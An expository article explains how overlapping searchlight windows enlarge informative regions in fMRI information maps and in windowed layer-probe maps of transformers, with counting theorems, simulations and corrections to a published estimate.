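# Searchlight artifacts in brain maps and in sliding-window probe maps of transformers

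## How searchlight maps and probe maps are made

A searchlight map is an image of the brain that shows where patterns of activity carry information about what a person sees, does or thinks. Neuroscientists make one by running a statistical test on a small ball of tissue around each point of a brain scan and recording the result at the ball's centre. Because neighbouring balls overlap, a single informative spot can affect the results at many centres, and the area marked on the map can be much larger than the tissue that carries the information. This enlargement is called a searchlight artifact. Researchers who study language models make similar maps, called probe maps, by training simple classifiers on a model's internal activity at successive layers and plotting their accuracy. If each classifier uses a window of several neighbouring layers, the windows also overlap, and a peak on the plot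 may be wider than the range of layers that carry the information.

### From single voxels to patterns

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity by detecting the extra oxygenated blood that flows to the area around active neurons. The signal peaks about six seconds after the neurons fire and can cover more tissue than they do. A scan divides the brain into a regular grid of small blocks, or voxels, each 1 to 5 mm wide, and yields one value per voxel at each time point. The doctoral thesis *Functional magnetic resonance imaging of the human object-vision system* (Kriegeskorte, 2004), which includes an early account of the searchlight method, puts the number of these parallel measurements in the tens of thousands.

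Researchers conventionally use such data to look for activation. For example, an experimenter shows volunteers faces and then other objects, and searches for voxels whose signal is stronger during the faces. Single voxels are noisy, so the analyst first smooths the images, replacing each voxel's value with a weighted average over its surroundings. The smoothing kernel is usually 4 to 8 mm wide, according to *Analyzing for information, not activation, to exploit high-resolution fMRI* (Kriegeskorte and Bandettini, 2007).

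Averaging works well when all the voxels in a region respond in the same direction. When some respond more to faces and their neighbours more to houses, the differences cancel, even though the region as a whole distinguishes the two. Suppose that each of k voxels differs between two conditions by δ standard deviations of its noise, some upwards and some downwards, and that the noise is independent from voxel to voxel. If we flip the signs of the voxels that go down and add up all k, the difference is kδ and the standard deviation of the noise is √k, so the conditions are δ√k standard deviations apart. Thirty voxels with a δ of 0.3 give a separation of about 1.6, whereas a plain average over the same voxels gives roughly zero if the signs balance. A classifier can learn the signs from the data.

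Kriegeskorte simulated such a case with 30 voxels. No single voxel showed a significant difference, but a test on all 30 together did. Kriegeskorte and Bandettini cite similar results from two 2005 experiments, one by Kamitani and Tong and the other by Haynes and Rees, in which volunteers looked at striped gratings at different angles. Single 3 mm voxels in early visual cortex hardly distinguished the angles, but weighted combinations of many voxels did. Haynes and Rees combined 100 voxels and could distinguish two orientations that a masking image had made invisible to the volunteers. Neither the best single voxel nor the region's average differed significantly between the two orientations.

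In a more extreme case, the conditions differ only in how voxels vary together. Two voxels might have the same average and spread under both conditions, but rise and fall together under one and in opposition under the other. No test on either voxel alone could detect this, however much data the experimenter collected. Kriegeskorte used this example but conceded that it has limited relevance to fMRI. Analysts normally assume that the noise has the same structure under every condition, so the conditions can differ only in their mean patterns, and any difference must appear in at least one single voxel. Under this assumption, testing many voxels together is useful because it makes weak differences detectable, and a positive result for a group of voxels may come mostly from one of them.

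### The searchlight procedure

The gratings experiments examined regions that the researchers had picked in advance. Kriegeskorte, Goebel and Bandettini (2006), in *Information-based functional brain mapping*, wanted to search the brain without knowing where to look, and proposed to move a ball-shaped "searchlight" through the whole scan. The procedure is short:

1. Choose a radius r.
2. Place a ball of radius r around one voxel and collect the signals of every voxel inside it.
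3. Compute a single number that measures how well these signals, taken together, distinguish the experimental conditions.
4. Write that number at the central voxel.
5. Repeat for every voxel in the scan, then set a threshold and colour the voxels that exceed it.

The finished image is an information map. In one example from Kriegeskorte and Bandettini, the voxels are 2 mm wide and the radius is 4 mm, so each ball holds 33 voxels. Two balls centred on neighbouring voxels share 20 of their 33 voxels. Each voxel gets its own test, but the tests are far from independent, as Kriegeskorte and Bandettini point out in a footnote.

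Researchers can choose the measure used in step 3. Kriegeskorte's thesis uses the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ, where Δ lists the difference between the two conditions at each voxel in the ball and Σ is the covariance of the noise. The measure therefore accounts for the noise that neighbouring voxels tend to share. Many later studies train a classifier instead. Hebart, Görgen and Haynes (2015), in *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)*, a software package for such analyses, describe the standard safeguard, cross-validation, in which researchers train the classifier on all runs except one, test it on the run left out, repeat this until every run has been the test, and average the accuracies. A typical application, *Flexible encoding of multiple task dimensions in human cerebral cortex*, did this for a ball of 33 voxels around every voxel in the brain, then checked at each voxel whether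 accuracy across the volunteers exceeded chance. Hebart and colleagues say that such a map can be read as "the local information content around each voxel", though it is easy to misread it as the information in the voxel itself, because the map assigns the ball's accuracy to that voxel.

Kriegeskorte, Goebel and Bandettini compared activation mapping with information mapping by planting patterns in simulated scans. They varied the size of the region that held the pattern and the strength of the pattern relative to the noise, and they repeated everything 40 times with fresh noise. They scored each method by the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms as the threshold moves. *Searchlight mapping reveals brain regions whose activity patterns carry particular information*, a summary of the experiment from the British brain-research unit MRC CBU, reports that information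 mapping detected subtle patterns and activation mapping did not. Smoothing the data beforehand made every method worse. The best radius was 4 or 5 mm in every case, regardless of the region's size, so the best radius for detecting a pattern is a poor guide to the pattern's size.

An earlier simulation in the thesis better shows the size of the advantage. Kriegeskorte planted discs 32 voxels across in a slice of 128 by 128 voxels, filled them with random patterns that differed between two conditions, and used a searchlight of 121 voxels. When the spread of the pattern was 0.3 times that of the noise, the searchlight separated discs from background almost perfectly, and the single-voxel contrast did much worse. At a ratio of 0.1, the searchlight could still find the discs, while the single-voxel contrast performed at chance. This is good evidence about detection but weaker evidence about borders,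 because a score for the whole image combines voxels missed inside a disc with voxels wrongly marked outside it. The planted patterns were also broad, with every voxel in the disc contributing, which is the situation the method was designed for.

In the thesis, Kriegeskorte also tested the searchlight on real scans of people looking at photographs of faces and objects. He ran the same analysis with a ball of 19 voxels and with a single voxel, which he calls the degenerate univariate case. The larger ball revealed two additional areas, in left inferotemporal and right occipital cortex. Ordinary smoothing with a 4 mm kernel enlarged the areas found by the single-voxel analysis but did not reveal the two additional ones.

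That contrast may suggest that a searchlight and a smoothing kernel are quite different things. They are closer than they look. Kriegeskorte and Bandettini mention a shortcut: compute the usual t value for each voxel (the difference between conditions divided by its standard error), square it, and smooth the squares with a ball-shaped kernel. The result is equivalent to a searchlight map that uses Euclidean distance as its test. Up to a constant, the value at voxel v is

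M(v) = sum of t(u)² over all voxels u within distance r of v.

Squaring removes the sign, so opposite responses no longer cancel. Summing the squared values then blurs the map, with equal weight for every voxel inside the ball and none for those outside. One voxel with a very large t² will raise the sum at every centre within distance r. The two authors regarded the smoothness of information maps as an advantage, because the maps show fewer, larger blobs instead of many small patches. These blobs are about the size of cortical areas, which makes them easier to relate to theories of the brain. The smoother maps are easier to read, but the size of the blobs depends partly on the radius the researcher chose.

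### Probing a transformer

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present the network as a series of additions to a running vector. Each token position starts with a vector of numbers that stands for its token. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. At any one token position,

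x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l),

where x(l) is the residual stream after layer l, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention block and m(l) the output of its feed-forward block, also known as the multilayer perceptron or MLP.

The attention block has several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head assigns a weight to the current position and to each earlier one, transforms the vectors at those positions, and takes their weighted sum. This carries information from earlier words to later ones. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get m(l). The outputs of the non-linear function are the activations of the layer's neurons.

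Researchers can read all of these quantities directly, without the delay and blur of a brain scan. It is much harder to tell what a given vector represents, and a probe is a simple tool for finding out. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model tracks if the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The researcher runs the model on 1,000 labelled sentences and stores the residual stream at the last token after layer 8. The researcher then fits a linear classifier on 800 of the sentences. It predicts "plural" when w·x + b is greater than zero, where x is the stored vector and the weights w and constant b are adjusted during fitting. The classifier's accuracy is then measured on the other 200 sentences. If singular and plural sentences are equally common and unrelated to the vector, the accuracy should be near 50%. An accuracy of 95% means that the vector contains information about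 the label that a weighted sum can extract.

Repeating this for every layer and plotting accuracy against layer number gives a layer sweep. Ferrando and colleagues divide interpretability methods into those that localize the components responsible for a prediction and those that decode the information stored in a model's representations. Probing is a decoding method, but readers may be tempted to treat a layer sweep as localization and conclude, for example, that the model processes grammatical number in layers 6 to 9. They may be tempted to read information maps of the brain the same way.

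### One recipe for both kinds of map

The resemblance is more than a loose one. Viswanathan, Cieslak and Grafton (2012), in *On the geometric structure of fMRI searchlight-based information maps*, reduced the searchlight to its bare geometry, and hardly anything in their version is specific to brains. It needs a set of units, a distance d between units, a radius r, a test, and a rule that assigns the result to a place. The window around unit v is

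S(v, r) = all units u with d(u, v) ≤ r.

The test returns 1 if the values in the window together predict the label well enough, and 0 otherwise. The result is written at v. Changing only the units and the distance gives a map of a transformer.

| Map | Unit | Values each unit supplies | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain searchlight | voxel | one signal value | millimetres |
| Probes over layers | layer | a vector of activations | difference in layer number |
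| Probes over tokens | token position | a vector of activations | difference in position |
| Probes over neurons | neuron | one activation | difference in index |

Even in neuroscience, researchers choose how to measure distance. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* measured it along the folded surface of the cortex, so its searchlights were discs with a 9 mm radius instead of balls. *Searching through functional space reveals distributed visual, auditory, and semantic coding* (Kumar, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) ignored anatomy and grouped voxels by how similarly they behave. It is harder to define "nearby" inside a network, especially for neurons, but the procedure can be run with any distance measure.

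The ordinary layer sweep is this recipe with r = 0. Each window holds one layer, so the accuracy at layer 8 depends only on layer 8. This corresponds to Kriegeskorte's single-voxel searchlight, except that a voxel supplies one number, while a layer supplies a vector that may have thousands of entries. The sweep can therefore detect patterns spread over many entries in the same layer, but not patterns that appear only when two layers are read together.

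A researcher can give a probe several neighboring layers at once by raising the window's radius, r. With r = 1, the probe for layer 8 receives the vectors of layers 7, 8 and 9 joined end to end, and the researcher plots its accuracy at layer 8. The probe for layer 9 receives layers 8, 9 and 10. A window of radius r holds 2r + 1 units, or fewer near the ends of the line. The same method works along the tokens of a sentence or the numbered neurons of a layer, and the resulting plot is called a window probe map. With a radius of 1 or 2, the probe must fit three or five times as many weights from the same number of sentences, which can reduce its predictive power. Hebart and colleagues list this loss as the "curse of dimensionality".

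The other drawback is that the map is harder to interpret. *Prioritizing spatial accuracy in high-resolution fMRI data using multivariate feature weight mapping* illustrates the problem for the brain with an imaginary scan in which a single voxel carries all the information. Every searchlight that contains this voxel looks informative, so the map shows a blob instead of a dot. The same can happen in a 24-layer transformer when a map is made with r = 2 from the activations of each layer's MLP neurons. Suppose accuracy is high at layers 10 to 14 and near chance everywhere else. The windows centered on these five layers all contain layer 12, so layer 12 alone could have produced the whole stretch, even if the other four layers don't carry the label. In any map of this kind, the width of a marked stretch may partly reflect the window rather than the network.

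## Why one informative voxel marks a whole searchlight

The five-layer stretch produced by layer 12 alone is an instance of a general result. Viswanathan and colleagues asked what the size and shape of a blob on an information map reveal about the pattern that produced it. Earlier papers had treated this question as a reason for cautious wording, but Viswanathan and colleagues approached it by counting how many searchlights contain a given voxel or group of voxels. This count depends only on geometry, and one assumption about the statistical test connects it to the map.

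### The assumption behind the proof

Write I(G) for the result of the yes-or-no test on a group of voxels G, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The assumption, which Viswanathan and colleagues call superset informativeness, is:

If I(G) = 1, then I(S) = 1 for every searchlight S that contains all of G.

Suppose a single voxel predicts whether a volunteer is looking at a face. A searchlight that contains this voxel and 32 noise voxels should also predict it, because the classifier can give the noise voxels a weight of zero.

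For an ideal classifier, which knows all the relevant probabilities, this is provable. Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues (2012), in *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features*, write out a proof in the course of working out which clinical signs best diagnose scrapie, a disease of sheep. A short version goes like this. Take an animal with a particular combination of signs. Let a be the probability that an animal has scrapie and shows this combination, and b the probability that it has some other disease and shows the same combination. The best guess is whichever is more probable, so the unavoidable error is the smaller of the two, min(a, b). Now the vet checks one more sign. This splits a into a₁ + a₂ (sign present, sign absent) and b into b₁ + b₂, and the error becomes

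min(a₁, b₁) + min(a₂, b₂).

The first term is at most a₁ and the second is at most a₂, so their sum is at most a. By the same reasoning, the sum is at most b. Adding a new sign therefore never increases the error, even if the sign is useless.

Real classifiers have to estimate these probabilities from limited data, so they face the curse of dimensionality. Kuncheva and colleagues describe the "peaking phenomenon", in which error falls as features are added, then rises past some number of features. A searchlight can therefore contain an informative voxel and still fail the test. Viswanathan and colleagues accept this, mention small samples and badly chosen classifiers as possible causes, and present their theorems as the best case for the method. But a classifier that never misses an informative voxel also makes that voxel's mark on the map as large as possible.

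The remaining conditions are milder. The test must ignore where in the searchlight each voxel sits, as ordinary classifiers do. The grid must continue evenly in every direction, so the proof does not cover searchlights cut short by the edge of the brain or analyses that exclude white matter. The theorems also concern one person's map. A blog post about the paper, *needles and haystacks* (2012), notes that they do not cover group maps, which combine many volunteers' results.

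### How many searchlights hold a voxel

If voxel u lies within distance r of voxel v, then v lies within r of u. The searchlights that contain v are therefore exactly those centred on the voxels in v's own searchlight. So if a searchlight holds N voxels, v lies in N searchlights. This is Theorem 3 in the paper, and it follows from the symmetry of distance alone. Under superset informativeness, every searchlight that contains an informative voxel is also informative, so one informative voxel marks N centres, which form a copy of the searchlight with that voxel in the middle.

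With the 33-voxel ball from the previous section, one informative voxel marks 33 centres. The number rises steeply with the radius. On a grid of 3 mm voxels, a ball holds 7 voxels at a radius of 4 mm, 81 at 8 mm and 257 at 12 mm. Doubling the radius from 4 to 8 mm therefore makes the region marked by one voxel more than eleven times as large in the same scan.

A joint pattern is a group of voxels that passes the test only when the classifier reads all of them, so a searchlight must contain every member to detect it. The searchlights that contain a voxel a have their centres in a ball around a, and those that contain a second voxel b have their centres in a ball of the same size around b. The searchlights that contain both have their centres where the two balls overlap. The ball around b is the ball around a shifted by some distance, and the shift moves at least one voxel outside the original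 ball, so the overlap is smaller than either ball. Each further member can only shrink the overlap or leave it unchanged. A group of two or more voxels therefore lies in fewer than N searchlights (Theorem 4). If two members are more than 2r apart, no searchlight contains both, and the pattern marks no searchlight.

When each searchlight is a 33-voxel ball, a voxel that is informative by itself marks 33 centres. A joint pattern made of two neighbouring voxels marks only 20, because the balls centred on those two voxels share 20 voxels.

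### Why a larger radius marks more

Theorem 6 extends this to changes in the radius. Any group that fits into a searchlight of the smaller radius lies in more searchlights of the larger one. If the searchlight of radius r₁ centred on voxel c holds a group G, a larger searchlight centred on c holds it too. Every member of G is also at most r₁ plus one voxel width from each of c's immediate neighbours. If the larger radius r₂ is at least r₁ plus one voxel width, the searchlights centred on those neighbours therefore hold G as well. The set of centres whose searchlights hold G gains a border at least one voxel thick.

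Viswanathan and colleagues state the theorem for any increase in radius that adds voxels to the searchlight, which is slightly too broad. On a flat grid of 3 mm voxels, a disc with a 6 mm radius holds 13 voxels and a disc with an 8 mm radius holds 21. The 13-voxel disc fits inside the 21-voxel disc with the same centre but not inside any other. A joint pattern that needed all 13 voxels would therefore mark only one centre at either radius. The number of marked centres never falls as the radius grows, but it is certain to rise for every pattern only if the radius grows by at least one voxel width. The exception does not affect single voxels, because an informative voxel marks as many centres as there are voxels in the searchlight.

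Theorem 7 is about F(r), the number of informative searchlights on the whole map at radius r. If some but not all searchlights are informative at r₁, then F(r₂) is greater than F(r₁). Every marked voxel stays marked, because its new searchlight contains the old one, which was already informative. Since some voxels are marked and others are not, at least one marked voxel v has an unmarked neighbour w. Once the radius has grown by a voxel width, the searchlight around w contains the old searchlight around v, so w becomes marked, as does every other unmarked voxel next to a marked one.

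The theorem requires that some searchlights pass at r₁ and others do not. If none pass, there is no marked area to enlarge. A larger radius might then detect a joint pattern among voxels that lie far apart, but this is not guaranteed. If all pass, the marked area already covers the whole map and cannot grow.

The proof does not require a pattern that spans several voxels. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore argue against measuring a method's sensitivity by the number of informative searchlights, because a researcher can raise that number by choosing a larger radius. A better classifier would not solve the problem, because the number grows most with radius when superset informativeness holds perfectly. The blog post *needles and haystacks* also calls interpreting the number of significant voxels "fraught with danger". Asadi, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A heuristic information cluster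 search approach for precise functional brain mapping*, list a related limitation of searchlights: a few highly informative voxels can make a whole subregion look informative, more so at larger radii. According to an estimate in the 2012 paper, a sparse grid of single voxels could even mark an entire brain.

### The needle and the haystack

Viswanathan and colleagues illustrated the theorems with simulated responses to two conditions, A and B, with 300 samples of each. They simulated a single slice, so each searchlight was a disc. They ran the analysis at radii of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 mm, which gave discs of 5, 13, 21, 37 and 49 voxels. For each disc they trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that places a straight boundary as far as possible from the nearest samples of each class. They measured its accuracy by cross-validation, leaving out one sample at a time.

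In the first simulation, one voxel responded to the conditions and the rest contained only noise. The responsive voxel's average response was +2 under A and −2 under B, with noise of standard deviation 1, so an ideal classifier could get about 98% of samples right from that voxel alone. Viswanathan and colleagues made the set-up favourable by choosing a large sample to bring the classifier close to superset informativeness.

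The result matched Theorem 3 exactly. At each radius, the centres with accuracy above 80% formed a single cluster with the size, shape and position of the searchlight around the informative voxel. The cluster grew from 5 voxels to 49 as the radius increased from 4 to 12 mm. Viswanathan and colleagues call this the needle-in-the-haystack effect, because one voxel (the needle) produces a large cluster (the haystack).

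Along a line through the informative voxel, accuracy formed a plateau as wide as the searchlight and dropped sharply at both edges. The plateau arises because the classifier receives the same useful signal wherever the voxel sits in the disc. The earlier shortcut of summing squared t values would also produce a plateau. Smoothing with the usual bell-shaped kernel would instead have produced a peak at the informative voxel and a gradual decline around it.

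The plateau makes the coordinates of the highest accuracy an unreliable guide to where the information is. Noise determines which centre on the plateau scores highest, so the reported peak could be anywhere within distance r of the informative voxel. The middle of the plateau would be a better guess if no other informative voxels are nearby.

The second simulation involved two voxels. Voxel 1 had an average response of zero under both conditions. Voxel 2 averaged +0.5 under A and −0.5 under B, again with a standard deviation of 1. The noise in voxel 1 was always equal and opposite to the noise in voxel 2. Voxel 1 alone therefore contains no information about the condition, and an ideal classifier that reads only voxel 2 would be right about 69% of the time. But a classifier that adds the two responses can separate the conditions completely, because the noise cancels and leaves exactly +0.5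 under A and −0.5 under B.

Viswanathan and colleagues ran this simulation with separations of 2 and 3 voxels. With the threshold at 60%, every map showed a full disc centred on voxel 2, because voxel 2 can pass this threshold by itself and so acts as another needle. The joint pattern appeared only as a core of accuracies above 80% inside the disc, at the centres whose searchlights held both voxels. At a separation of 2, the 4 mm map had no core and the 8 mm map had one. At a separation of 3, no searchlight with a radius of 4, 6 or 8 mm could hold both voxels, so none of those maps had a core. Every core was smaller than the searchlight, as Theorem 4 requires.

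They call this the haystack-in-the-needle effect, because a pattern spread over several voxels marks a smaller area than a single voxel does. The name fits the core better than it fits the map a researcher would see at 60%. *Prioritizing spatial accuracy in high-resolution fMRI data using multivariate feature weight mapping* describes a purer example, in which two voxels each carry some information but too little to pass alone. Only searchlights that contain both voxels are marked, so the map highlights the area between them and misses much of the area around each one.

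The threshold alone can determine whether such a pair counts as a joint pattern. Suppose that two neighbouring voxels each separate the conditions by one standard deviation and that their noise is independent. An ideal classifier reaches about 69% with either voxel and 76% with both. At a threshold of 75%, only searchlights that contain both voxels pass, and with the 33-voxel ball the map marks 20 centres. At a threshold of 65%, either voxel is enough, so the map marks every centre whose searchlight contains at least one of them. That gives 33 + 33 − 20 = 46 centres, more than twice as many.

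### The same counts on a line

Layers and token positions form a line, so the counting reduces to short formulas. With the units numbered in order, the window centred on unit c runs from c − r to c + r. The formulas ignore the ends of the line and assume superset informativeness.

An informative unit at position p lies in every window centred between p − r and p + r. It marks

2r + 1 centres.

A joint pair at positions p and p + d needs a window that reaches both. Its centre must be at p + d − r or later to reach the far unit, and at p + r or earlier to reach the near one. The pair marks

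2r + 1 − d centres,

and none at all once d exceeds 2r.

If k adjacent units, from p to p + k − 1, are each informative alone, a window needs to reach only one of them. The marked stretch runs from p − r to p + k − 1 + r, which is

k + 2r centres.

With r = 2, an informative unit at position 12 marks centres 10 to 14. A joint pair at 12 and 13 marks centres 11 to 14. Units at 11, 12 and 13 that are each informative alone mark centres 9 to 15. The formula for a joint pair also applies to larger joint patterns, because a window that reaches the first and last members contains everything between them. Five adjacent units that are informative only together have d = 4, so at r = 2 they mark one centre.

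A joint pair at positions 10 and 14 also marks only one centre at r = 2, unit 12, which carries no information. The two informative units remain unmarked. Whenever d is greater than r but no greater than 2r, the map marks only a stretch between the two informative units.

This can lead to what the blog post *searchlight analysis interpretation* (2013) calls a worst-case scenario. A researcher finds a significant cluster on a searchlight map and writes about the brain region where it lies, but a new classifier trained only on the cluster's voxels might fail. The post attributes the error to the common mistake of treating a searchlight as its central voxel. In the example with units 10 and 14, the new classifier would receive only unit 12 and perform at chance, even if every test on the original map had been perfect.

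According to the post, information found at the scale of a searchlight may also be missing at larger scales. In theory, superset informativeness rules this out if the larger region contains an informative searchlight, but the peaking phenomenon can cause it in practice.

All three formulas rise by 2 when r rises by 1, so enlarging the window widens the marked stretch equally for each kind of signal and cannot show which kind is present. A larger window also makes the kinds look more alike. At r = 1, a single unit marks 3 centres and an adjacent joint pair marks 2. At r = 10, they mark 21 and 20, a difference that one wrong test result could erase.

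### Joint patterns and redundant signals

According to the abstract of the 2012 paper, small patterns can produce a larger signature on the map than large ones. The blog post *needles and haystacks* describes this more loosely as a large informative area turning into a small one. This happens with joint patterns because a searchlight has to include every voxel in the pattern, so the marked area shrinks as the pattern gains voxels. When a signal is redundant, meaning that each of several voxels carries it on its own, a searchlight needs to include only one of them, so an extra voxel can only enlarge the marked area or leave it unchanged.

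The general rule covers both cases. It uses every group of voxels that can pass the test and contains no smaller group that can. For each group, it takes the overlap of the balls around the members, and the map marks every centre in at least one of these overlaps. A joint pattern contributes a single overlap of several balls. In a redundant signal, each group is one voxel and contributes a full ball, so the map marks the union of the balls. On the flat grid of 3 mm voxels, this rule gives the following numbers of marked centres, where the pairs lie along a row of the grid.

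| Radius | One informative voxel | Joint pair, adjacent | Joint pair, two voxels between | Adjacent pair, each informative alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 5 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 6 mm | 13 | 8 | 2 | 18 |
| 8 mm | 21 | 16 | 6 | 26 |
| 10 mm | 37 | 30 | 16 | 44 |
| 12 mm | 49 | 40 | 26 | 58 |

At every radius, two adjacent voxels mark a larger area of the map than one voxel does if their signal is redundant, and a smaller area if it is joint. The pair is the same size in both cases, so its size alone does not predict how large an area it marks.

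For redundant signals, searchlights do enlarge small patterns more than large ones, relative to their real size. On a line with r = 2, one informative unit marks 5 centres, five times its true width. Ten adjacent units that are each informative alone mark 14 centres, only 1.4 times their true width. The window adds the same 2r centres to both, which is a much larger proportion of the narrow signal's width.

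A simulation in *Prioritizing spatial accuracy in high-resolution fMRI data using multivariate feature weight mapping* fits this pattern. It used 30 scans of slightly smoothed noise, 15 for each of two classes. The signal was an offset of half the standard deviation of the original noise, inside three pairs of flat blocks, each 6 by 6 voxels across. The blocks were 1 voxel thick with a gap of 4 voxels between them in the first pair, 2 thick with a gap of 2 in the second, and 3 thick with no gap in the third. Each pair therefore spanned 6 voxels from top to bottom, but the signal filled 2, 4 or 6 of them.

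The searchlight had a radius of 3 voxels. If every searchlight that touched a block passed, the marked column for each pair would be 6 + 2 × 3 = 12 voxels high, including the gap. That would exaggerate the signal's height sixfold for the thinnest blocks, threefold for the middle pair and twofold for the thickest. These figures are upper limits, because the offset was weak and many searchlights that only grazed a block would fail. The searchlight could find up to 100% of the informative voxels, but at these settings it also marked many voxels outside the blocks, mainly around the thin and medium ones, and labelled the empty gap in the middle pair as highly informative.

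Many signals are neither purely joint nor purely redundant. Kuncheva and colleagues give an example with two clinical signs that are independent of each other within each disease. Guessing from the base rates gives an error of 0.30. The second sign alone lowers this by 0.06, to 0.24. The first sign alone lowers it to 0.22, and adding the second then lowers it by almost 0.10, to 0.123. The second sign is therefore informative alone but more useful when combined with the first. If these signs were voxels, either would pass an accuracy threshold of 75% alone, but passing a threshold of 85% would require both.

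Asadi and colleagues try to handle both kinds of signal by letting the group of voxels change shape. Their algorithm starts from one voxel and adds neighbours that help it distinguish the classes. It then removes voxels that have become redundant and repeats the two steps until no neighbour helps. The algorithm assigns the result to the whole group rather than to the centre of a ball. However, it may remove an informative voxel because another voxel carries the same signal.

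A searchlight map has no such list of members, and the size of a mark is not enough to reconstruct one. Suppose that no unit on a line passes the test alone, but units 11 and 12 pass together, and so do units 12 and 13. At r = 2, the first pair marks centres 10 to 13 and the second marks centres 11 to 14. Together they mark centres 10 to 14, exactly as unit 12 would if it carried all the information itself. The two cases also produce identical maps at r = 1, r = 3 and every larger radius. The maps differ only at r = 0, where each unit is tested alone and unit 12 passes only if it carries all the information itself.

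## How far real brain maps follow the theorem

### A map that covered almost the whole brain

Poldrack, Halchenko and Hanson made information maps with searchlights of two sizes in *Decoding the Large-Scale Structure of Brain Function by Classifying Mental States Across Individuals* (2009). Viswanathan and colleagues report that every searchlight with a radius of 8 mm was informative except those in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain. At a radius of 4 mm, the informative area did not cover the brain in this way.

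The number of informative searchlights grew with the radius, which is the direction of change that Theorem 7 requires. The maps don't show why it grew, because two very different brains could produce the same pair.

In the first brain, a random 5% of the voxels are informative on their own, and the rest contain only noise. A 4 mm searchlight covers 7 voxels and has a 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%, chance of including at least one informative voxel. An 8 mm searchlight covers 81 voxels, which raises the chance to 98%. Under superset informativeness, increasing the radius would therefore expand the marked area from about 30% of the map to nearly all of it, although the same 5% of voxels are informative.

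In the second brain, every voxel carries a very weak signal, with the two conditions 0.1 standard deviations apart and independent noise. An ideal classifier is right about 55% of the time with 7 such voxels and about 67% of the time with 81. With a threshold of 60%, the larger searchlights pass everywhere and the smaller ones fail. The larger searchlights are correct here, because there is information in every voxel.

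The Poldrack maps are thus consistent with the theorem but do not test it, because a test would need to establish separately which voxels carry the signal.

### How many voxels would mark a whole brain

The 2009 result led Viswanathan and colleagues to ask how few informative voxels could mark every searchlight centre in a brain. They approximated the brain as a box of 52 × 63 × 45 voxels (147,420 in total), each 3 mm wide, and divided it into cubes with one informative voxel at the middle of each. With cubes 7 voxels wide, which they matched to a searchlight radius of 8 mm, they got "a mere 430 voxels".

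This figure contradicts their Theorem 3, by which one informative voxel marks only 81 centres at this radius. So 430 voxels can mark at most 430 × 81 = 34,830 centres, or 24% of the box. Marking all 147,420 would take at least 1,820 informative voxels, even if their searchlights did not overlap.

The paper mistakenly uses a cube 7 voxels wide, which is large enough to contain the 8 mm searchlight, but the cube must fit inside the searchlight for the argument to work. The cube's corners lie 3 voxels from its middle in each of the three directions, which puts them 3√3 voxels, or about 15.6 mm, away. One informative voxel per cube would therefore mark the whole map only if the searchlight radius were about twice as large as the paper assumes. The paper's estimate of 5,460 voxels for 4 mm searchlights has the same problem. Each of these voxels would mark 7 searchlight centres, so together they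 would mark 26% of the box, and the true minimum is at least 21,060 voxels.

The paper also gives 430 voxels as about 0.003% of the total, but the correct figure is 0.29%. It seems to report the proportion 0.003 as a percentage.

A block of 3 × 3 × 5 voxels fits inside an 8 mm searchlight, because its corners are about 7.3 mm from its middle. It takes 18 × 21 × 9 = 3,402 such blocks to fill the box, so that many well-placed voxels are enough. The smallest number that works is therefore between 1,820 and 3,402, or 1.2% to 2.3% of all voxels. That is four to eight times the published estimate, but still a small share of the brain, so the warning that Viswanathan and colleagues drew from that estimate still holds. Even spacing marks the whole map with the fewest voxels, however. If 2% of the voxels were informative and lay at random, they would mark about 80% of the map.

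Viswanathan and colleagues add that the voxels might distinguish the conditions through "true signal or by random chance". Chance is a less plausible explanation for a whole brain. If a test passes 5% of searchlights that contain no signal, whatever their radius, chance alone will mark an average of 5% of the map.

### When a larger searchlight detects less

All of these counts assume superset informativeness, which often fails with real data once a searchlight includes dozens of useless voxels. The manual for the brain-scan analysis software BrainVoyager warns that a classifier given a very large region may generalise poorly because the region includes too many "noise" voxels. Gotsopoulos (2018) describes the underlying problem as overfitting, where a classifier with far more voxels than samples can be highly accurate on its training data but fail on new data.

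A simple classifier shows how large the loss can be. Suppose that one voxel in a searchlight separates two conditions by δ standard deviations and that q other voxels contain only independent noise. The classifier gives each voxel a weight equal to the difference between its average responses to the two conditions in the training data. The informative voxel gets a weight of about δ. The noise voxels should get zero, but with m training trials per condition their weights scatter around zero with a variance of 2/m. Each of these accidental weights adds noise to the classifier's weighted sum. The separation between the conditions falls from δ to about

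δ² / √(δ² + 2q/m).

If the classifier places its boundary halfway between the conditions, its accuracy is the share of a normal distribution below half this value. For a voxel with δ = 1, this gives the following accuracies.

| Voxels the classifier reads | 20 training trials per condition | 200 training trials per condition |
|---|---|---|
| The informative voxel alone | 69% | 69% |
| 4 mm searchlight (7 voxels) | 65% | 69% |
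| 8 mm searchlight (81 voxels) | 57% | 65% |
| 12 mm searchlight (257 voxels) | 54% | 60% |

With a threshold of 60% and 20 trials per condition, the voxel marks 7 centres at a radius of 4 mm and none at 8 mm, so enlarging the searchlight removes the blob. With 200 trials per condition, it marks 7 centres at 4 mm and 81 at 8 mm, as the theorem predicts. A real map would be more ragged in both cases, because a classifier's measured accuracy on only 40 trials typically differs from its true accuracy by about 8 percentage points.

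Collecting more data can therefore make the enlargement worse, because the extra trials help the classifier ignore noise voxels and so detect the informative voxel from further away. Extra trials matter much less when the signal is strong. In the needle-in-the-haystack simulation, where δ was 4 with 300 samples per condition, the same formula predicts that adding 48 noise voxels lowers accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points. The simulation's exact match to the theorem is therefore unsurprising, and it is weak evidence about experiments with faint signals and few trials.

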